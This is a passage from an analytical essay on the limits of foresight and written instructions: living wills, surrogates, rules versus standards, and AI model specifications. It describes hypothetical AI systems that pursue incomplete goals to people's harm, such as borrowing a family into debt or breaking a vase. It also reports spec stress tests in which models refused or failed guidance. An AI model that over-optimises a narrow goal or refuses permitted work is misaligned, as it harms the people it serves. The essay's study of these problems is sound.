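The difference can be much larger when people choose a treatment instead of rating a condition. Slevin and colleagues (1990) asked people how likely a cure would have to be for them to accept harsh chemotherapy. Newly diagnosed cancer patients typically said 1%, while similar people without cancer typically said 50%. A healthy person who wrote "no chemotherapy unless it will probably work" would therefore refuse treatments that many patients would accept.

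Patients' judgments can be unreliable too. The patients here had a strong reason to hope, and people with cancer often misjudge what chemotherapy can do. *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer* reviews eight studies of expectations of chemotherapy and finds that patients tended to overestimate its benefits. In one study, only a third of patients recognised that it offered no chance of a cure. Some thought it had to hurt to work. A patient who accepts a 1% chance while believing that the real chance is much higher is not yet making an informed choice. Under the informed standard, neither the healthy person's answer nor the patient's is reliable until someone has corrected the mistaken beliefs behind it.

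Illness can also make people want less treatment. Researchers interviewed 401 people over 65 once a year for three years, asking whether they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of four serious illnesses. The 88 people who spent more than 48 hours in hospital during that time had an extra interview about two weeks after going home. They wanted less treatment than before their stay, but by the next annual interview, several months later, their wishes had almost returned to where they started. The drop was larger for resuscitation and for artificial feeding and hydration than for less invasive treatments.

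Because the answers went down and came back up, most of the dip can't have been a lasting change of mind. People who still felt weak and sore may have projected that feeling onto the imaginary illnesses, in which case the interviews before and after the dip are the better guide to what they want. Or they may have learned how unpleasant hospital treatment is and then forgotten. The interview two weeks after the hospital stay would then be the best of the three, and a directive written long before or after a stay would leave out what they had learned. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, and all of the answers were about imaginary illnesses.

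### Moral choices on paper and in the laboratory

AI developers often ask people to judge matters other than their own future. For example, a rater may have to say what a system should do when every option harms someone. Psychologists have tested whether people in such situations do what they say they would, mostly with versions of the *trolley problem*, in which a person can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one other person.

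Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a real version of the trolley problem with mice. Each of 192 students came into a laboratory alone and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students did not know that. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

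Of the students who only read about the choice, 34% said they would leave the shock on the five mice, while 16% of those who faced it in the laboratory did. Most students in both groups chose to save the five, so a system that followed the majority would have made the same choice whichever group it was trained on. A system meant to act for one particular student would have been more likely to choose wrongly.

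The students had also rated ten ordinary trolley-style dilemmas on a five-point scale. With each extra point in favour of sacrificing one person to save many, the odds that a student said they would press the imaginary button roughly doubled. The odds of pressing the real one rose by an estimated 35%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that hypothetical answers have little value for predicting behaviour.

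This goes further than the data allow. The published figures are consistent with a true effect on the real choice anywhere from a one-third drop in the odds to nearly a tripling, which includes the doubling found for the imaginary choice. In the ten dilemmas, students also judged what was morally appropriate, while in the laboratory they had to act, and people sometimes do what they think is wrong. On average, the students were 55% sure that no shock would come. Colman, Gold and Pulford objected in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the study was not the first such comparison and that it had replaced human victims with mice.

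*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes a later experiment, this time with human volunteers and real shocks. Its 794 participants could let two volunteers receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." These people may have been following one principle throughout, which had no effect on the first choice because nobody had suffered yet, though a study of response instability might count them as inconsistent. The standard dilemmas happen once, to strangers with no past, so people have no occasion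 to mention this kind of fairness, and a system trained on their answers would not learn about it.

People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas can help predict their choices years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, went back to 301 people who had answered trolley problems four or five years earlier. This time the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonus payments. People who had always minimised the number of deaths were more likely to minimise the number of lost payments, and people who had let more people die when they could have saved them were more likely to let more payments be lost. The evidence of consistency was weaker for people who had pulled the lever when doing so caused more harm. Because only $1 payments were at stake, the result is weak evidence of how people would act if a real life depended on them.

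*Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical* (2025) found that when people chose which of several patients should get a scarce treatment, their choices often conflicted with the policy they later endorsed. The paper suggests that they had no policy in mind when they chose, and formed a preference from the particular patients they were considering. Another possibility is that choosing between particular patients makes people more emotional than judging a policy does. AI developers collect both kinds of judgment, as comparisons and as written principles, and the two could conflict in the same way even if every rater were careful.

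### Judging AI answers before anyone has used them

People need criteria to grade an AI model's outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this problem *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. Some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs people see.

Suppose a doctor starts grading AI summaries of patients' records on two criteria, brevity and accuracy. The tenth summary is short and accurate but leaves out a penicillin allergy, so the doctor marks it down and adds a criterion about allergies. The first nine grades are now out of date, since some of those summaries may have left out allergies too. The twentieth summary lists everything the patient has ever called an allergy, including mushrooms, which the patient only dislikes, and the doctor has to revise the criteria again.

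The doctor's values have not changed. If someone had asked at the start whether a summary should mention a penicillin allergy, the doctor would have said yes, just as the patient with lung cancer could have answered a question about a failing heart. The difficulty is knowing what to ask. Grading a batch of outputs first is a good way to find out, but it reveals only the kinds of mistake in that batch. A new model may make different ones, so developers can't assume that a rubric will remain complete.

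If two doctors graded the same summaries in a different order and ended up with different criteria, that would suggest that grading partly creates their standards instead of revealing them. Developers could test this by shuffling the order and comparing the final rubrics.

Even settled criteria may not help people judge an answer whose consequences they have not yet seen. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate an AI answer twice. When it detected a chatbot conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, it asked the user to rate the answers. If a related email later arrived in the user's Gmail account, the extension showed them the old conversation and asked for new ratings.

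Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, more than two thirds of them about homework, and 71 of these got a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. The changes were mostly for the worse:

| What participants rated | Ratings that changed (of 71) | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
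| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The interviews suggest some reasons. One participant had asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and confidently emailed the answer to colleagues, one of whom replied that the policy no longer existed. Another participant followed a recipe that had looked fine, but needed help from YouTube to finish it. More information could also raise a rating. A third participant read several papers after a chat about a school project and decided that the AI's answer was better than it had first seemed.

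The results in the table are weaker than they look. Of the five kinds of rating the paper tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If nothing had really changed, a shift at least that large would appear in a given rating about 4.5% of the time, and the chance of seeing one in at least one of the five would be roughly one in five.

The clarity result rests on little data. All 29 ratings that changed went down. If those ratings were independent, chance would produce a result this one-sided less than once in 200 million tries, yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.068. The same test gives that value when four people all move in the same direction, so it seems to have compared participants rather than single ratings. That is sensible, because one person's ratings tend to move together, but it means the study's effective sample size is eight people, not 71 follow-ups.

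The study also does not show that people changed their minds because they had used an answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that a related email does not prove that anyone acted on the AI's advice. They asked for a second rating only when there was such an email, so the ratings might have dropped anyway. If most first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, even random changes would mostly have been downward. One participant also said that answering the repeated surveys had made them more critical of the AI's flattery.

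Still, the study measures something ordinary training data leaves out. The contractors who trained OpenAI's model rated answers they would never use, so they could judge whether a recipe was easy to read but not whether it made enough food.

### What might improve foresight

The easiest remedy is to describe the situation better. Reminding people that they might adapt to an illness brought their ratings of it closer to patients' ratings. In moral dilemmas, Kusev and colleagues (2016) found that people who received full information about an action and its consequences were more willing to sacrifice one to save several, and decided faster, than people who received only part of it. Students who thought they were deciding about real mice were also more willing to make this kind of sacrifice than students given a hypothetical choice. Some of the difference between hypothetical and real choices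 may therefore come from incomplete descriptions, although two effects in the same direction are weak evidence for this.

A fuller description of a situation can include only what its author thinks of, and it can push people towards an answer. A scenario that dwells on how well patients adapt will lead fewer people to refuse treatment than one that dwells on the tubes, even if both are accurate. To show that a description improves foresight, researchers would have to check whether it brings people's answers closer to what they say once they are in the situation, not just whether it changes their answers.

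There is less evidence that deliberation helps. The rationing paper suggests that people might be more consistent if they thought about their preferred policy before choosing between patients, but leaves this for future research. Dickinson found that people who did well on a test of *cognitive reflection*, the habit of checking a tempting first answer, were less likely to destroy more payments than necessary. This compares different people, so it doesn't show that asking someone to think harder would have the same effect. Thinking harder also can't supply facts a person doesn't have. For example, the participant who trusted ChatGPT about the workplace policy needed a better-informed colleague.

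People learn things from experience that they wouldn't have thought to ask about. *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer* reports that patients often changed their minds about how they wanted to receive chemotherapy after having it. Intensive care doctors sometimes use experience deliberately in a *time-limited trial*, where they start treatment, agree on a date to review it, and then decide with the family whether to continue. Sviri and colleagues say such trials may improve meetings between doctors and families and reduce the length and intensity of treatment. They also note that nobody is sure how long a trial should last, and that the outlook for patients over 80 is especially uncertain in the first seven days.

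A trial would suit the patient with heart failure fairly well. The doctors expect to know within days whether the ventilator is working, and most ethical frameworks treat stopping a treatment as no worse than never starting it. But the trial would begin by putting the patient on the ventilator they refused. Patients on ventilators may also be too ill or too heavily sedated to say what the experience is like, so someone else would often have to make the judgment at the end of the trial.

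Developers can also run trials in which a system does limited tasks and people judge the results after using them. Trials could reveal missing criteria and misplaced trust before the system does anything important, but they work only for decisions that people can try out and then reverse.

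## Why written instructions leave cases undecided

Grading a batch of outputs or trying a treatment for a few days can show people what they forgot to specify, and they can then write it down. But a finite text may have to cover an unlimited number of situations, so someone applying it will eventually meet a case it doesn't decide. Lawyers and economists studied this problem long before anyone wrote instructions for an AI system.

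### A bicycle in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are. Hart thought that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of rules *open texture*.

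The council that runs the park could define a vehicle as anything with a motor. This would let the bicycle in but keep out a motorised wheelchair. The council could add an exception for medical devices, but then someone would have to decide whether a mobility scooter hired by a tired tourist counts as one.

Hart thought the difficulty lay in the council's aim as well as its wording. The council wanted peace and quiet, and it had cars in mind. It never thought about electric toy cars, so it never decided how much quiet it would give up for the children who enjoy them. When a toy car turns up, someone has to make that choice, which makes the council's aim more definite than it was before. Looking for the council's intention won't help if it had none on this point.

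Some gaps are easier to fill than others. The doctor grading AI summaries already wanted allergies included and only needed to be asked, while the council would have to think before it could answer. Someone applying a text often can't tell which kind of gap they have found, because the wording would look the same either way.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart the same year. He imagined local patriots wanting to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. Fuller concluded that people rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that look easy. A defender of Hart could answer that the rule does cover the truck and that the council should make an exception. On either view, the park keeper can't decide what to do from the wording alone.

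The patient's refusal of ventilation is an example of Fuller's problem more than Hart's, because a better definition of "ventilation" would not help the doctors determine whether the patient meant the refusal to apply in this case.

### Deciding before or after

If no text can settle every case, its author has to choose what to settle in advance. Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, analysed this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a *rule*, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a *standard*. Kaplow distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers set the speed limit before anyone drives, while a court decides afterwards whether a driver's speed was reasonable. The distinction doesn't depend on how complicated the law is, since a rule can run to a hundred pages and a standard can depend on one simple question.

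A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more to use, because each driver has to guess what a court would think and the court then has to work it out. If those were the only costs, a rule would be worth writing when:

number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

If a rule takes 100 extra hours to write and saves one hour per case, it saves time overall only if it applies to more than 100 cases. A sensible author will therefore leave out most of the unusual cases, even ones they have thought of.

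A rule for a rare case can still be worth writing when a mistake would do great harm. Suppose a case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever arising, and a rule would prevent harm equivalent to a million hours of work if it does. On average the rule prevents harm equivalent to 1,000 hours of work, so it is worth spending 100 hours to write it. This is a good reason to write firm rules against rare disasters, but people can only write them for disasters that someone has foreseen.

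Standards require people to guess how a rule applies before anyone has ruled on their case, and this matters more when a decision is irreversible. A driver who misjudges a reasonable speed may get a fine, and other drivers can learn from the ruling. If a decision can't be undone, the ruling comes too late to correct it, so the outcome depends on how well the driver guessed. An AI system that follows a standard also has to act on its own guess.

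### Contracts and implied terms

Economists call a contract *complete* if it settles what each side must do in every situation that could arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system's reward function is much like a contract with a worker and is incomplete for similar reasons. Designers can't think of everything, and covering every case they do think of would take too much work. Some of what they want is also hard to put into a form anyone can check. Developers can't train a system on something they don't know how to score, just as a court can't enforce a term about something it can't verify.

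Even agreements that look complete usually leave something out. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer agrees to pay a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Parties to a contract may also leave gaps deliberately. If they expect to know more later, they may plan to renegotiate or let a third party fill in the details. Developers do something similar when they release a system and revise its goals afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe cases in which adding a term makes a contract worse. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can lead to better teaching, even though it doesn't reward any particular result.

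Human contracts mostly work despite their gaps because people fill them in. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot and a worker who both have to carry boxes across a room and find a vase in the way. The robot's reward depends only on the boxes, so it knocks the vase over. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker walks around the vase. Courts, customs and the worker's own conscience add an implied term about not breaking things, and both sides counted on this when they made the agreement.

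A robot rewarded for carrying boxes might break a vase in its path. Adding implied terms to its reward, such as not breaking the vase, would still leave cases undecided. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or those same people might consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that listing a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they want systems that can work out what the people around them would accept.

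AI has changed a good deal in this respect since 2018. The robot in the example had no information except its reward, while a modern language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can easily predict that people don't want their vases broken. This is why Askell and colleagues expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default. But a system that can predict what people want doesn't necessarily act on that prediction, and it may still break the vase if its training rewards only moving the boxes.

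### What happens to whatever a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes mathematically what happens when a system pursues an incomplete goal as far as it can. In the model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. The system's goal includes only J of these features, where J is smaller than L.

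They illustrate this with a service that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only those. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each:

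| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes things better, because the designers had too little of what it was told to increase. Past the halfway point it makes things worse, while its score keeps rising. Designers who tested the system only early on would conclude that the goal was good.

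Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a stable state, every feature omitted from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources for something that counts towards the goal.

Here the damage stops because variety and well-being can't fall below zero. Some features have no such floor. Suppose an assistant manages $10,000 for a family that cares equally about comfort and savings. Measure both in thousands of dollars, so that c + s = 10, and let the family's well-being be −2^(−c) − 2^(−s), where zero is as good as life can get. The family tells the assistant only to make them comfortable:

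| Comfort (c) | Savings (s) | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 | −5 | −32 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

Once the savings have gone, the assistant borrows. Each extra $1,000 of debt roughly doubles the harm, and only the bank's willingness to lend limits the losses. The paper's main theorem generalises this. If an omitted feature can fall far enough, a system that fully pursues the incomplete goal will push the person below any given level of well-being, however low, whichever features the goal includes.

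The theorem assumes that the system optimises completely and that the goal never changes. It also assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or unacceptable. This last assumption holds when each extra unit of a feature is worth less and less compared with what must be given up to get it, as comfort is for the family. It would fail if people cared so much about one feature that enough of it could make up for any loss elsewhere.

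Relaxing the assumptions suggests two ways to prevent the harm. If the assistant had to leave the family's savings unchanged, a gain in comfort would be a real gain, but a designer would then have to keep the system from affecting many things that nobody has written down. The family could also revise the goal repeatedly, each time choosing the features that mattered most relative to the resources they required. In the recommendation example, this would mean starting with revenue and engagement and stopping the system when all four features reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revision makes things steadily better, provided that the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. The second condition fails when a decision is irreversible, because people have no time to react.

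A complete list of features wouldn't be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose goals include everything people care about but trade the features off differently. In its example, an AI system at a restaurant is meant to serve many meals and satisfy the customers. If it puts too much weight on the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and satisfy nobody.

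Cross and colleagues also show that a very small error can be enough to cause disaster. At a railway junction with two switches, one of the four possible settings makes two trains crash. A system could copy people's ratings of the other three exactly and still choose the crash if it rated that setting too highly. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one wrong rating could still cause a crash. This proves that disastrous goals can pass a strict test, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural goals that pass such a test to be well aligned. They still suggest building systems that optimise less hard, for example by picking from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one.

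### How well living wills guide doctors

Doctors read living wills with plenty of common sense and don't push the wording to its extreme. Living wills therefore show how much trouble an incomplete text causes even for a sensible human reader.

The best-known evidence comes from SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients that began in the late 1980s. Teno and colleagues (1997), in *Do Advance Directives Provide Instructions That Direct Care?*, went through the records of 4,804 of its patients at five teaching hospitals:

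| What the records held | Number |
|---|---|
| Advance directives (from 569 patients) | 688 |
| Instructions beyond naming a surrogate or using standard living-will wording | 90 |
| Specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment | 36 |
| Instructions to forgo such treatment in the patient's current situation | 22 |
| Patients among these 22 whose care matched the instruction | 9 |

Only about 3% of the directives specifically told doctors to withhold treatment in the patient's actual situation. In two of the 13 cases where care didn't match the directive, the patient may have changed their mind after coming to hospital. The other documents may still have been useful, since about two thirds of the directives appointed someone to decide. But most of the written instructions were too general to settle whether to give a particular treatment.

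In *Enough* (2004), the psychologist Angela Fagerlin and the law professor Carl Schneider argued that such results were to be expected. A living will works only if people write one, know what they will want, state it clearly, and get the document to those who will treat them, who must then understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider thought that living wills failed at every step and that better forms would not fix this.

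In "Enough: The Failure of the Living Will" (2004), Fagerlin and Schneider cite evidence that living wills fail for several reasons. Fewer than a fifth of Americans had one at the time, despite years of encouragement. The Institute of Medicine later cited a 2012 California survey in which only 23% of people had put their wishes in writing. People's preferences change, and they misjudge what illness will be like. The forms are hard to read, and a phrase such as "no reasonable hope of recovery" leaves many borderline cases. In one study Fagerlin and Schneider cite, only about a quarter of the hospital charts of patients with directives recorded them accurately.

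All five steps must also succeed together. If each succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 33% of the time. Improving one step therefore helps less than its advocates may hope. Fagerlin and Schneider recommended that most people appoint a surrogate instead of writing instructions. They made an exception for patients whose crisis is close, whose medical situation is clear and whose wishes are strong and specific, because those patients have much less to foresee.

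Medicine can also change after someone signs their instructions. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a feeding tube that doctors developed for infants and later used widely in older people, including many with dementia. Someone who wrote about feeding tubes before that change could hardly have had the later use in mind.

The case against living wills is weaker than it looked in 2004. In *Advance Directives and Outcomes of Surrogate Decision Making before Death*, Silveira, Kim and Langa (2010) studied Americans who died at 60 or older by asking someone close to each of them about the final days. About two thirds of those who had needed decisions but could no longer make them had a directive. Of those who had asked for limited care in a living will, 83% received it, as did 97% of those who had asked for comfort care.

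Most living wills asked for less treatment, so if most dying patients receive limited care anyway, these figures could be high even if nobody read the documents. Silveira and colleagues also compared people with and without living wills, and found that those with one had about a third of the odds of receiving all possible care of those without. But people who write living wills may differ from others in ways that researchers can't fully correct for, and relatives may have remembered the care as closer to the patient's wishes than it was. Patients who asked for all possible care would be the most demanding test, but there were only ten, and five of them received it.

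These results don't really contradict SUPPORT. Silveira and colleagues asked whether care went in the general direction the patient wanted, while Teno and colleagues looked for instructions that could decide a particular treatment. A document can give a general direction without deciding a particular treatment. The heart failure patient's doctors would have known from "limited care" not to do everything, but a few days on a ventilator could be either limited or aggressive care.

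People who write directives may differ from those who don't, a problem that a randomised trial avoids. In *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care in elderly patients*, Detering, Hancock and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 309 hospital patients in Melbourne, all aged 80 or over, either to usual care alone or to usual care with an offer of conversations with trained facilitators. The facilitators helped patients think about their goals, encouraged them to appoint a surrogate and involved their families where possible. Fifty-six patients died within six months. Doctors knew and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who had been offered the conversations (86%), but of only 8 of the 27 who had received usual care alone (30%). Bereaved relatives of patients offered the conversations also had less anxiety and depression.

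This is a large effect, but part of it comes from how the trial counted failures. If nobody had asked about a patient's wishes, the case counted as a failure even if the care was exactly what the patient would have chosen. The trial also tested much more than a document. The patients were old and already in hospital, so they had less to imagine than a healthy person of 50, and their families had often heard the reasons behind their wishes. The Institute of Medicine similarly called living wills "disappointingly ineffective" but was more hopeful about continuing conversations. Conversations probably help because someone else then knows the patient's reasons and can apply them to a case the patient never mentioned.

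### Three documents for AI systems

AI companies also have to choose what to decide in advance. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had each published a long document on how their models should behave. The three documents differ most in what a model should do in cases the text doesn't settle.

Anthropic relies mostly on the model's judgment and keeps firm rules, or "hard constraints", for a few especially high-stakes behaviours. One such rule is never to provide meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Kaplow's reasoning would suggest a firm rule here, because the danger is easy to foresee and one mistake could be catastrophic.

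Even these rules leave some cases unclear, since someone has to decide what help is meaningful. Claude's constitution applies the hard constraints only in flagrant cases, where the model would clearly and knowingly be doing the forbidden thing, and leaves unclear cases to the model's general judgment. The constraints also can't conflict with each other, because they limit only what the model itself does, so it can always satisfy all of them by refusing. Refusing may still be wrong for other reasons, as it would be for a doctor who refused to treat the patient with heart failure.

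Where the constitution is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, based on its text, its explanations and Claude's understanding of its authors' intentions. This is close to Fuller's view of how to read a law. The law professor Yuval Shany points out in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution also contains defined terms, ranked priorities and many examples, so Claude has more than broad principles to work from.

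OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on its order of authority, although no customer can lift its firm safety limits. The model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. The Spec opens with the company's broad aims, such as preventing serious harm, but OpenAI does not want its models to independently pursue the larger goal of benefiting humanity. A model should therefore fill a gap in an instruction based on what the person who gave it wanted, not on what would be best for the world.

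Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models is 37 pages long and should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bans certain actions outright, and Microsoft has asked for comments on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to complete it is to work around the rules.

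| | Fixed as a rule | Left to the model | When the text runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | A few hard constraints | How to weigh most considerations | Choose the most coherent reading, given the authors' reasons |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Safety limits and the order of authority | What an unclear instruction was meant to achieve | Follow the spirit of the instruction |
| Microsoft's draft | Banned actions, shutdown, human control | How to do the task within those limits | Give up the task before human control |

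If the robot's boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment and a company rule forbids it to damage property, a model trained on Microsoft's draft should leave the boxes where they are if it can't get past the vase without breaking it. One trained on the Model Spec should consider whether the rule comes from someone with more authority than the person who wants the boxes, and what each of them meant. One trained on Claude's constitution should give some weight to both the rule and the patients' needs. Microsoft's approach is the easiest to predict and would probably do the least damage if the model's judgment were poor, but it does the most harm when failing the task would be disastrous. All three models could do better by asking someone, if anyone is available.

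### Looking for gaps on purpose

People who write instructions can look for undecided cases before they arise. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Language models then wrote requests in which the two values in a pair conflicted. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50%. Doing exactly what the user asks would mislead the board.

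Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. In a set of about 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models disagreed with one another on more than 70,000.

Models from different companies follow different documents, so some disagreement between them is no surprise. The more informative test used five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the Model Spec. Three models acted as judges, each with the complete Spec in front of it, and decided by majority whether an answer complied. Answers that the judges found ambiguous counted as failures:

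| Requests (1,000 of each) | All five models complied | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, there may be no answer that follows the rules. The figures partly support this. In the last row, all five models complied on 17.9% of requests. If each answer had failed independently and at the same rate, all five would have failed together on only about 0.2% of requests. They did so on 5.1%, so the failures cluster on particular requests. But the five models came from one company and may share flaws, which would also make them fail together.

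The individual cases are more convincing. In some, two principles contradicted each other. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with dangerous activities. A model may be unable to do both when a request for risky information might come from a researcher. Other cases involved open texture. A parent wanted a science curriculum for home schooling that left out evolution and climate change. One judge model approved an answer that listed only accurate science, while another judged it inaccurate because of the omissions. The Spec requires accuracy but doesn't specify whether omissions can make an answer inaccurate.

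In a third kind of case, the text gave no guidance. A user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer, although some were much more useful to a frightened person than others.

The judges' disagreements may be the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to settle cases in writing. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time on average. Because they flagged about 40% of the answers, they would have agreed on 52% by chance, so their kappa was only 0.42. The judges had the whole document, unlimited patience and one answer to assess at a time, but they still disagreed about whether a model should refuse to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in modern slang. One thought that refusing was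 in the user's interest, and another thought that the family could do what it liked with its own story.

The requests were designed to be difficult, so none of this shows how often a model meets such a conflict in ordinary use. Companies have also since revised their documents and replaced their models. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe tests that OpenAI now uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec, and say the company updates the document when it finds new cases that need specifying. Like court rulings, these updates turn part of a standard into a rule for later cases, but they can't help with the first case of its kind.

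### Whether reasons carry further than examples

A model has to go beyond its written instructions, so it matters how developers teach it to do so. Anthropic believes that explaining the reasons for a rule helps a model apply it to new situations. Claude's constitution gives the example of a rule that the model should always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions. If developers enforced this even when it did the person no good, the model might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people, which would do damage in cases that have nothing to do with emotions.

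In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models on feedback from an AI system that followed written principles. For some models, the system followed a list of specific principles, such as ones against seeking power. For others, it followed roughly one sentence, which asked for whatever is best for humanity. The largest models trained with that sentence became fairly harmless and expressed no interest in power, although the sentence didn't mention power. The specific principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

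In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models to recall the company's safety policies and reason about how those policies applied before answering. In one experiment, the safety training used only ordinary English requests, but the model handled harmful requests that were encoded or in other languages about as well as a model trained on such requests. A model that had only memorised English examples would probably have done worse.

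Neither result settles whether reasons are better than examples. A harmful request in French is the same request in different words, so the policy already covered it and the model only had to recognise it. The undecided cases are those where the policy gives no clear answer, whatever language the request is in. Kundu and colleagues compared a general principle with specific ones, none of which included much explanation.

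A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same verdicts about the same cases, but give only one copy the reasons for each verdict. Researchers would then give both copies conflicts that the verdicts didn't cover, and compare their answers with what the people who wrote the reasons say they want in those conflicts. Researchers would need to ask these people afresh because the original document doesn't contain the answers. Both copies should also get the same amount of training text, since otherwise the explanations might help simply by adding more of it.

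Even if explaining the reasons for rules turns out to help, those reasons can be incomplete, just as rules can. If a council banned vehicles from a park "to keep the park quiet", that reason would justify excluding a motorbike but not a silent electric van, even though the van could run over someone having a picnic.

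## How accurately relatives and doctors predict a patient's choices

When a patient's instructions don't settle a case, doctors usually ask a relative. If the patient with heart failure has a daughter, she may know whether the patient meant to refuse all ventilators or only to avoid dying slowly on one. Under the substituted judgment standard, she should give the answer the patient would have given. Researchers have tested how often relatives predict that answer correctly.

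### Guessing the patient's answers

Researchers study patients who can still speak for themselves, because an unconscious patient can't say whether a relative guessed correctly. The patient reads about hypothetical illnesses and chooses treatments, while a surrogate separately reads the same descriptions and predicts the patient's choices. The researchers then count how often the predictions match the choices. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, quote a typical scenario. The patient has had a major stroke, has been in a coma for months and can't breathe without a machine. The doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. The question is whether the doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops.

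An earlier review by the same team, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), combined 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than those who hadn't.

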